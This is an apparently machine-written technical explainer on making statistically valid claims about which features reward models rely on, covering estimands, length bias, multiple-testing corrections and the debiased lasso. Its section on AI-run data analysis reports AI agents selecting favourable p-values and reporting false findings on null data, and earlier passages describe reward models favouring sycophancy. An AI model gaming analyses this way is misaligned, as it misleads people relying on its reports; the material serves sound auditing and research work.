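# Making statistically valid claims about which features a learned reward model relies on

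## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to say that it relies on a feature?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number that represents how good the answer is. Companies that build large language models use reward models in place of human judges because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. A reward model is usually a large language model with a different output layer, so people cannot tell what raises or lowers the score by reading its parameters. Researchers mostly study reward models by scoring many answers and looking for properties of the text that correlate with high scores. Some have reported that reward models favour long answers, lists, confident wording, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of correctness.

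"The reward model relies on length" is a statistical claim with at least three readings, and it can be true of a network under one reading and false under another. The intended reading determines what data could support the claim and what would count as an error.

### Training on pairs of answers

Training starts from preference data. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers and picks one. The chosen answer is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$. Developers then take an existing language model and add a layer that turns its internal state into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, with a linear predictor on top of the last hidden layer. Its developers trained it for one pass through the human preference pairs because longer training gave worse results.

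The link between scores and choices comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that $y^+$ wins at

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in score. The Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, and the textbook adds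 that using it does not imply that human values really are scalar or logistic.

The formula depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Preference data therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, because adding any amount $b(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). A score of 3.1 means nothing without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. An audit that pools answers to many prompts will include these arbitrary shifts in its results unless the auditor compares answers to the same prompt.

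The main use of the score is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model $\pi$ generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts $\pi$ towards answers with high scores while a penalty keeps it near the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The exact solution makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Raising one answer's score by $\beta$ multiplies its odds relative to any other answer by about 2.7, so a small, systematic bonus for some irrelevant property can have a large effect when $\beta$ is small. *One Bias After Another*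 (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also mentions using the score to pick the best of several sampled answers, filter training data, and automate red-teaming, which is the machine search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour.

### Computed, labelled and internal features

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as a function $\phi(x,y)$ that maps a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ to a number. Auditors get these numbers in three ways.

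Researchers can compute features from the text. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) counted characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold type, and calculated the share of an answer's words that also occur in the prompt. Such features take little effort to compute, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same result.

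Whether an answer agrees with the user's opinion is harder to measure, because a person or a language model following written instructions has to read the answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured length by counting tokens (the word pieces that language models process) and prompted a language model to label some of the other properties. An attribute is a property, described in words, that an answer either has or lacks.

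Internal features are activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. Shinoda and colleagues ranked a reward model's neurons by how closely their activations followed each computed feature, then selected those at the two extremes, fewer than 2% of the total. Fein and colleagues used directions instead of single neurons. They subtracted the average activations on concise answers from the average on verbose ones and treated the difference as an axis for verbosity. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active components out of many, produce large numbers of internal features. These features are unlabeled, so someone has to decide what each one represents.

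The finding can depend on how a feature is measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of AI answers mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The study measured each attribute both with a formula applied to the text and by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. People who cared about an attribute favoured answers from models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the text formula for it. The raters were human, but the same difficulty applies directly to reward models. A claim that a reward model rewards informativeness is about one particular measure of informativeness, and a different measure with the same name may give the opposite result.

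### Three target quantities

A claim's target quantity, or estimand, is the exact number the claim is about. The three quantities below are all averages over a population of prompts and answers, and the auditor has to choose that population.

The simplest is the difference in mean score. Let $W=1$ for answers that have the attribute and $W=0$ for answers that lack it, and write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the mean scores of the two groups. Then

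$$\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_0,\qquad \mu_w=\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid W=w\,].$$

Anyone with labelled answers can estimate $\Delta$ by subtracting one average from another, but the estimate also reflects anything correlated with the attribute. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset in which the negative answers also have more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing positive with negative answers then measures typos and formatting along with sentiment, and can show a large gap even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

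A more demanding reading asks whether the feature tells us anything about the score once we know the other measured features. With features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, the null hypothesis (the statement a test tries to reject) is that feature $j$ adds nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid \phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid \text{all features except }\phi_j\,].$$

A stricter version requires the whole distribution of scores, and not only its mean, to be the same with and without knowledge of $\phi_j$. With hundreds of features neither version is easy to check directly, so auditors often settle for a weight in a linear approximation. Collect the features in a vector $\phi$, with a constant 1 at the front, and define

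$$\beta=\arg\min_{b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b^{\top}\phi)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r].$$

The weight $\beta_j$ is how much the best linear prediction of the score changes when $\phi_j$ increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, show that $\beta$ is well defined even if the reward model is not linear, as long as the variables have finite variances and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends this interpretation to nearly any type of regression, including one that predicts which of two answers scores higher instead of the scores themselves.

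The drawback of this generality is that the weight on a feature depends on the population and on which other features are in the list. Berk and colleagues note that adding a feature can reverse the sign of another feature's weight. To see how the population matters, suppose a score rises by 1 for every 100 words up to 300 words and is flat after that. The weight on length is 0.01 per word in a sample of answers under 300 words and zero in a sample of answers over 300 words, even though the network is the same. The weight also doesn't reliably show whether the null hypothesis above is true. It can be zero when the score depends on length in a U shape, and it can be nonzero when length is merely correlated with the nonlinear part of another feature's effect.

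The reading closest to what most people mean is causal: what happens to the score if we change this attribute and nothing else? Reber and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(X,Y(1))-r(X,Y(0))\,\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of an answer, identical except that one has the attribute and the other lacks it. ATE stands for average treatment effect, the usual name in statistics for an average causal effect. Ordinary data contain only one of the two versions, so somebody has to write the other, and there are methods that have a language model do the rewriting. The average can also run over a narrower group. Removing an attribute from the answers that have it may move the score by a different amount from adding it to those that lack it, and Reber and colleagues found that the two can differ substantially.

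Lengthening a response while changing nothing else still requires a choice about what to add. Repeating earlier points and adding another example both make the response longer, but each edit defines its own causal effect of length on the reward. The instruction to the rewriter is therefore, in practice, part of the definition of that effect.

### A score that ignores length

An example shows how much the three quantities can differ. A reward model gives 2 to every correct answer and 0 to every incorrect one, regardless of length. Half the answers are correct, and 80% of the correct answers are long, compared with 20% of the incorrect ones.

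Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer a score of 2 and every incorrect answer a score of 0, regardless of length. It scores 50 long answers, of which 40 are correct, and 50 short answers, of which 10 are correct. The mean score is 1.6 for the long answers and 0.4 for the short ones, a difference of 1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to winning 77% of comparisons, which would look like a serious length bias.

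Among correct answers, though, long and short ones both score 2, and among incorrect answers both score 0. An auditor who records length and correctness finds a weight of 0 for length and 2 for correctness. Padding or trimming an answer without changing whether it is correct doesn't change its score, so the average causal effect of length is also 0.

A larger sample does not help an auditor who looks only at means, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the same difference of 1.2. With 100 long and 100 short answers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.11, so a 95% interval would typically run from 0.98 to 1.42, and the test correctly rejects the hypothesis of equal means. If 20% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones in the sample had been long, the difference would have been −1.2, and the auditor would have reported that the same network penalises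 length.

An auditor can control for correctness only as well as they can measure it. Suppose a grader marks answers right or wrong and errs on one answer in ten, regardless of length. The weight on length is then 0.56. Among the answers marked correct, the long ones are more likely to be truly correct, so length still helps predict the score after controlling for the grader's mark.

| Target quantity for length | True correctness recorded | Correctness label wrong for 10% of answers | Only length recorded |
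|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean score | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight given the other recorded features | 0 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues estimated that the difference in means for length was much larger than its causal effect. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive comparison, but that is probably too strong as a general rule. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems. They paired an incorrect answer first with a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, and then with a verbose version of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. If length made no difference, a model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases, but none of the five did. An older model picked the correct answer far more often when it was verbose, while several newer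 ones did so less often. A language model produced the verbose versions in a single rewrite, which may have changed more than the length, but correctness alone cannot explain the differences because both versions were correct.

### Where chance enters

Once trained, a reward model is a fixed function that always gives the same text the same score, which raises the question of what a p-value or confidence interval could describe.

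Sampling is one source of uncertainty, because an auditor scores a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and wants to draw conclusions about the prompts that users will send. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a test perturbs the text, an average drop on a finite test set is a descriptive statistic, and cannot by itself rule out that the drop is due to the particular sample. The unit of sampling is usually the prompt, so ten answers to each of fifty prompts are a sample of fifty, and a standard error that treats all 500 answers as independent can be much too small.

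Then there is everything in the text that the features miss. We can always write

$$r(x,y)=\beta^{\top}\phi(x,y)+\delta(x,y),$$

where $\delta$ is whatever the linear approximation leaves over. In a physics experiment the leftover would include measurement noise. Here it consists of the tone, the facts, the typos and the rest of the answer, together with any curvature in how the score responds to the measured features. None of it is random once the text is given, yet it acts like noise, because a new sample of texts brings a new set of leftovers. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, illustrate this with a response that is an exact, curved function of one variable. Two samples of five points from the same curve give two different fitted lines, though there is no error anywhere in the data.

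The textbook formula for standard errors assumes that the residuals have the same spread everywhere and no pattern, but there is no reason to expect this with a reward model. "Sandwich" standard errors drop the assumption and estimate the spread from the residuals. In data on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that two building-use variables had t-values of 2.7 and 2.8 by the usual formula, above the conventional threshold of about 2. With sandwich standard errors, the values fell to 1.9 and 1.5.

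Labels and text edits also introduce randomness. Annotators disagree with each other, and a language model that labels answers can label the same answer differently when its instructions are reworded. A language model that rewrites answers samples its words at random and may make changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber and colleagues saw GPT-4o correct typos when it was meant to change something else. If these errors are biased in one direction, they do not average out as the sample grows. Even unbiased errors can create a weight where there should be none, as the grader in the example above shows. A confidence interval computed from the scores alone does not account for any of these sources of error.

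Training is the last source of variation. If the developers had shuffled the preference pairs differently, they would have ended up with a somewhat different network. Someone auditing one published reward model can ignore this variation, but a claim about what a training recipe produces requires a sample of several training runs.

### Preference data, reward model and trained language model

The reward model, the human choices it was trained on, and the language model later trained on its scores can each depend on a feature. These dependences are easy to confuse, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

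Preference data record annotators' choices, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating as ground truth. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and may pick the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or the confident one even when it is wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset that many open reward models train on. Where only one answer had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They then built new pairs that differed mainly in one of five properties, and collected new human judgements and reward-model scores for them. Averaged across the properties, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices, so an auditor who used only the human judgements to infer the model's average correlation would have got its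 sign wrong.

Some of a reward model's behavior comes from the language model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma ranked words like "love" near the top, while those built on Meta's Llama scored words like "freedom" relatively higher. To rule out differences in data, they trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical preference pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. Reducing it much took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. Single words are unusual answers, and the effect may not be as strong for paragraphs. Still, identical data can yield reward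 models with different preferences, so inspecting the data could not have revealed those differences.

Findings about a reward model may not carry over to the language model trained on it. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards answers that may be rare in the auditor's sample, and Lamparth and colleagues stress that the linear weights can be different there, because they depend on both the reward model and the population of answers. They trained a small Llama model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for every token. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident in its wording and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Someone who knew only that the penalty was for length would not have predicted the change in confidence.

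### Dependence without fault

Even if length is well established to have a causal effect on a reward model's scores, that does not show that the model is flawed, because thorough answers tend to be longer than vague ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that people often prefer more detailed answers and sometimes explicitly ask for them. It leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero.

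Fein and colleagues therefore set a narrower goal than a score that is neutral about length everywhere. They asked that, with correctness held fixed, verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to rank an incorrect answer above a correct one. The developers of the newer reward models in their study had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. The resulting models failed the test in the unexpected direction, sometimes ranking a concise incorrect answer above a verbose correct one.

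How much a reward model should rely on a feature may vary between users. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Any fixed bonus for length would therefore be wrong for some of these users, and a statistical test of whether the bonus exists cannot identify which ones.

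## Why does searching for features first make ordinary significance tests misleading?

A significance test assumes that the auditor chose the hypothesis before seeing the data. Auditors of reward models often score a few thousand answers first, look for properties that separate the high scores from the low ones, and then test those properties on the same answers. The test still produces a p-value, but the chance of a false finding can be many times the nominal 5%.

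### p-values, confidence intervals and power

Suppose an auditor decides in advance to test whether a reward model scores answers with emoji higher than answers without them. In the sample, answers with emoji score 0.30 higher on average, and this difference has a standard error of 0.12 (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples). Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of 2.5. The p-value is the probability of getting a z-score at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. In that case, z-scores from repeated samples would follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the p-value is 0.012.

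In general, a valid p-value is a number $p$ computed from the data that satisfies

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }\alpha\in[0,1]$$

when the null hypothesis is true. This is the definition that Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. An auditor who announces a finding whenever $p\le 0.05$ will make a false one in at most 5% of the tests where there is nothing to find. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because that also depends on how many of the tested features matter.

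A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here it is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from 0.06 to 0.54. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. With a standard error of 0.12, the test has 71% power to detect a true difference of 0.30 and 17% power to detect one of 0.12. Scoring four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and raise the power to detect the smaller difference to 52%.

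### Testing 200 irrelevant features

Now suppose the auditor tests 200 independent features, none of them related to the score. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant, so about 10 will. The chance that none does is $0.95^{200}$, less than 1 in 28,000.

If none of the 200 features matters, the largest z-score will average about 2.75, or about 2.97 if the auditor ignores the sign. The emoji result's z-score of 2.5 would be fairly good evidence if it were the only test, but it is below the average for the largest of 200 irrelevant features. Collecting more data does not lower these averages, because the z-score of an irrelevant feature has the same distribution at any sample size.

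The situation is not much better when a few of the features have real effects. If 10 of the 200 do and the test has 71% power, the auditor can expect about 7 true findings and 9.5 false ones. More than half of the significant results would then be false, even though each p-value was valid on its own.

### Real effects that look too large

Searching also inflates the estimated size of real effects. Suppose 20 attributes each raise the score by exactly 0.10, and the auditor estimates each effect with an independent standard error of 0.05. The largest estimate will average 0.19, nearly twice the true effect, because the auditor has picked the attribute with the largest upward sampling error. The usual 95% interval around that estimate contains the true value only 60% of the time.

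Reporting only significant results also exaggerates effect sizes, especially when power is low. If the true effect of emoji is 0.12 and the standard error is also 0.12, the positive estimates that reach significance average 0.30. Another team that repeats the audit on new prompts would probably find a much smaller effect and might wrongly conclude that the developers had partly fixed the bias.

### Where selection enters an audit

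Selection often begins before any calculation. An auditor who reads high-scoring answers and notices that many of them thank the user has already searched through every attribute a reader might have noticed.

The auditor can also choose how to measure a feature. If a language model labels whether an answer agrees with the user, the auditor can reword the labelling prompt and run it again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run, inspect and revise such an analysis immediately and as often as they like. Preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data) offers little protection when the labelling model is always available. With six independent wordings and no real effect, the smallest p-value falls below 0.05 in 26% of audits. Wordings of the same question usually give correlated results, which lowers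 this figure, but the smallest of several valid p-values is still generally not a valid p-value, as Ramdas (2026) notes in *The stable false discovery rate*.

The auditor doesn't have to pick the smallest every time. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated an analyst who tests six independent outcomes, reports the smallest p-value 80% of the time, and reports a random one otherwise. The chance of reporting a p-value of $u$ or less when nothing is real is then

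$$H(u)=0.2\,u+0.8\,\{1-(1-u)^6\}.$$

At $u=0.05$ this is 22%. To keep the error rate at 5%, the analyst would have to require a reported p-value of about 0.01.

Auditors can also drop data after seeing the results. A benchmark that shows no bias may then look noisy or unrepresentative, while one that shows the expected bias gets less scrutiny. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes AI assistants that recommended removing readings from unfavourable days when experimenters wanted a positive result. Similarly, if a team tests ten attributes on twenty reward models and reports only the three most striking of its 200 results, readers cannot tell how many others there were.

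This problem can arise even when the auditor formally runs only one test. Suppose they notice a gap for apologies in medical answers in a table of average scores, and test only that. With a different sample, the gap might have appeared for hedging in legal answers, and they would have tested that instead. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. It can happen without any intention to mislead, even if every analysis along the way is reasonable.

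Gunsilius and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. An ordinary test guarantees $P(p_q\le\alpha)\le\alpha$, where $p_q$ is the p-value of an analysis $q$ fixed in advance. A reader of the audit needs $P(p_q\le\alpha\mid Q=q)\le\alpha$, where $Q$ is the analysis the auditor chose. This second bound can fail badly if the auditor was more likely to choose $q$ when its p-value was small.

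### Two error rates for a list of findings

If the auditor can list all the hypotheses in advance, there are standard ways to correct for their number. Let $R$ be the number of findings and $V$ the number of those that are false. The two most common error rates are

$$\text{FWER}=P(V\ge 1),\qquad \text{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among those reported, counted as zero when the auditor reports nothing. If no feature has an effect, every finding is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the FDR is more lenient. An auditor who wants to claim that a particular reward model rewards sycophancy should probably control the FWER, while one who wants a list of candidates for further experiments can often accept an FDR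 of 5% or 10%.

The FDR is an average over repeated audits, so a particular list may contain a much larger share of false findings. It also applies to the whole list, so if an auditor includes dozens of obviously real features, such as correctness and fluency, a few false findings will barely affect it. The guarantee no longer applies if the auditor publishes only the surprising part of the list.

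### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose there are $m$ hypotheses and the auditor wants an error rate of at most $\alpha$.

The Bonferroni procedure rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. Each true null hypothesis has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of producing a false finding, and there are at most $m$ of them, so the FWER is at most $\alpha$.

Holm's procedure also controls the FWER:

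1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the hypotheses before it.

The looser thresholds still keep the chance of any false rejection to at most $\alpha$. Let $m_0$ be the number of true null hypotheses, and consider the first one that the auditor wrongly rejects. Every earlier rejection was correct, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses were still left and the threshold was at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most $\alpha$. Holm's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is simplicity.

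The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR:

1. Sort the p-values as $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le \alpha k/m$.
3. Reject the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values, including any that missed their own threshold along the way.

If $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true, then roughly $m_0\alpha k/m$ of them will have p-values below a cutoff of $\alpha k/m$ on average. As a share of $k$ findings, that is $\alpha m_0/m$, which is at most $\alpha$. The exact proof must account for $k$ depending on the data.

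Here are the thresholds for eight invented p-values with $\alpha=0.05$:

| Feature | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.0010 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.0068 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| Lists | 0.0120 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| Confident wording | 0.0270 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| Bold type | 0.0300 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
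| Jargon | 0.0410 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.2100 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| Apologies | 0.6200 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without correction, the auditor would report six features. Bonferroni leaves only length. Holm adds agreement with the user but stops at lists, whose p-value of 0.0120 is above the threshold of 0.00833. Benjamini–Hochberg gives five findings. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is 0.0300, for bold type, and every feature with a smaller p-value also counts. That includes confident wording, even though its p-value of 0.0270 is above its threshold of 0.0250.

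Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power, but the required sample grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raises the required z-score from 1.96 to 3.23 and the required sample by a factor of 2.1. By the same calculation, with 80% power, 200 comparisons require a z-score of 3.66 and about 2.6 times the original sample. An auditor with a fixed budget can therefore test many features, as long as the correction includes every feature tested.

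### Correlated features

Text features are strongly correlated. Long answers, for example, have more paragraphs, lists and bold type, so tests of these features tend to succeed or fail together.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid however the features depend on one another, but they can be too strict when features are strongly related. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* illustrates this for Holm with a list of comparisons that includes two identical methods, where the duplicate adds no information but makes the thresholds harder to meet. Similarly, an auditor who tests word count, token count and character count has to correct for three tests but learns little more than from one.

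Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR if the tests are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. One-sided tests with nonnegatively correlated normal estimates usually qualify, as Ramdas explains. Regression weights may not, because when two features are positively correlated, overestimating one weight tends to mean underestimating the other. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the FDR under any dependence by dividing every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$, which is 2.72 for eight hypotheses and 5.88 for 200. In the example above, only length is still significant under this procedure.

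Even when the guarantee holds, correlated features can produce long lists of false findings. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025), Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues simulated 10,000 biological datasets at a time, each with 100 observations of 10,000 features and no real effects. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% correctly returned nothing in more than 95% of them. In the rest, it sometimes falsely reported as many as 20% of all the features. In real metabolite data with shuffled labels, that figure reached about 85%. When one feature looks significant by chance, its correlated neighbours often do too, and each additional small p-value loosens the threshold for the others. A list of 300 internal features that seem to affect a reward model's score may therefore result from a single chance pattern in the sample.

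### When nobody knows how many hypotheses there were

These procedures need a value for $m$. Suppose an auditor tries five wordings of an attribute and the best gives a p-value of 0.004. Multiplying by five gives a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of 0.02. If the auditor also chose among four datasets and three length cutoffs, there were 60 possible analyses, and the corrected p-value is 0.24. The conclusion therefore depends on which choices the auditor remembers to count, even though the data are the same.

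Counting everything the auditor tried is still not enough. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, define the universe of hypotheses as all those that could have been selected, including those the analyst would have chosen had the data been different. When an analyst chooses freely after looking at the data, we know only that this universe contains the hypotheses they chose.

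Suppose an auditor could notice any of 1,000 independent attributes, none of which affects the score. The auditor picks the 20 most striking and tests them on the same answers. Their p-values will typically be about 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on up to 0.020. With $m=20$, Bonferroni and Holm each give two findings. Benjamini–Hochberg gives all 20, because its thresholds rise in steps of 0.0025 while the p-values rise in steps of only 0.001. Every finding is false, even though the auditor corrected for every test they ran. With $m=1{,}000$, the first Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would be 0.00005, and the same p-values would give no findings.

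Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) distinguish selection from double dipping in *Phantom Evidence*. Selection means trying many analyses and reporting the best, and an analyst can correct for it if they know the effective number of analyses, $m$. They argue that this correction does not fix double dipping, which is using the evaluation data to build the hypothesis or the measure. For example, an auditor might rewrite a labelling prompt until its labels match the reward model's scores, then test whether the labels predict those scores. The prompt now contains information about the scores, and no obvious value of $m$ describes how much. The auditor needs either fresh data or a test that accounts for the selection.

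### False positives in AI-run data analysis

AI agents, language models that write and run their own code, have made it easy to search through analyses. In recent experiments, such agents received data that contained no real effects. None of the experiments involved reward models, but an agent auditing a reward model would face a similar choice of outcomes, samples and measures.

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the regression details. Four agents reported p-values of 0.05 or less in 54% to 98% of runs. Testing 18 independent outcomes and reporting only the smallest p-value would produce such a result 60% of the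 time, and reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests. Some agents corrected for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

Prompting an agent for a compelling finding encourages it to select among its results. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents more freedom to report finding nothing. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It had to say whether its model would beat a forecast based on the historical average, and it was allowed to answer that no model would. In 110 samples with no real predictor, four agents claimed success in 16% to 44% of cases, while a conventional regression test with Holm's correction gave a false positive in 8%.

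Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. For comparison, Liu reran two of them without the rule. The detection rates below come from 80 samples with one weak but real predictor.

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, with rule | Detection, no rule | Detection, with rule |
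|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule made the agents much more cautious, and two of them then missed most real effects. Their high detection rates without the rule did not show skill, because none of the three clearly outperformed the conventional test when Liu loosened it to make as many false claims as each agent.

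In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues studied how these errors arise by shuffling every column of 11 real datasets, which destroyed any relationship between the variables, and asking OpenAI's Codex the original research questions. Codex sometimes still reported a strong relationship. In some cases it had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. A supervising agent could not reliably identify the unstable results. Its estimates of how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer correlated at only 0.18 with the actual frequency on the shuffled data.

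Reviewing the final report may not reveal that its result was selected from many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a question and had each agent fit 100 models and report one. Agents told to favour or oppose immigration reached different conclusions about its effect on support for welfare, even after the researchers had randomly scrambled the link between the two. Across four questions, 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another AI system. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and for 31 of them, most of the reviewers found no major error.

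It is less clear how easily a stated belief alone can bias an agent. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. The share that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents encouraged to search for support. Describing the hypothesis only as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which may have given its belief more opportunities to influence the result. Gunsilius and colleagues report that the newest models seem to resist this kind of steering, but those models still selected favourable results when given no belief to defend.

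## How does the debiased lasso put a confidence interval on one feature's weight?

The debiased lasso is a regression method for data with many features, possibly more than there are observations. It estimates a weight for each feature with the other features held fixed, and the estimate has an approximately normal sampling distribution. An auditor can therefore compute a confidence interval and a p-value for every feature on a list chosen in advance. Several groups of statisticians developed versions of the method around 2014.

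### The regression

Suppose an auditor has $n$ prompts with two answers each and has measured $K$ features of every answer. Scores are only comparable within a prompt, so the auditor works with differences. Let $g_i$ be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let $d_i$ be the list of $K$ differences in the features. The model is

$$g_i=\beta^{\top}d_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $\varepsilon_i$ contains everything the features miss. The model needs no constant if the auditor orders the two answers at random. Write $g$ for the column of score differences and $D$ for the table of feature differences, with $n$ rows, one per prompt, and $K$ columns.

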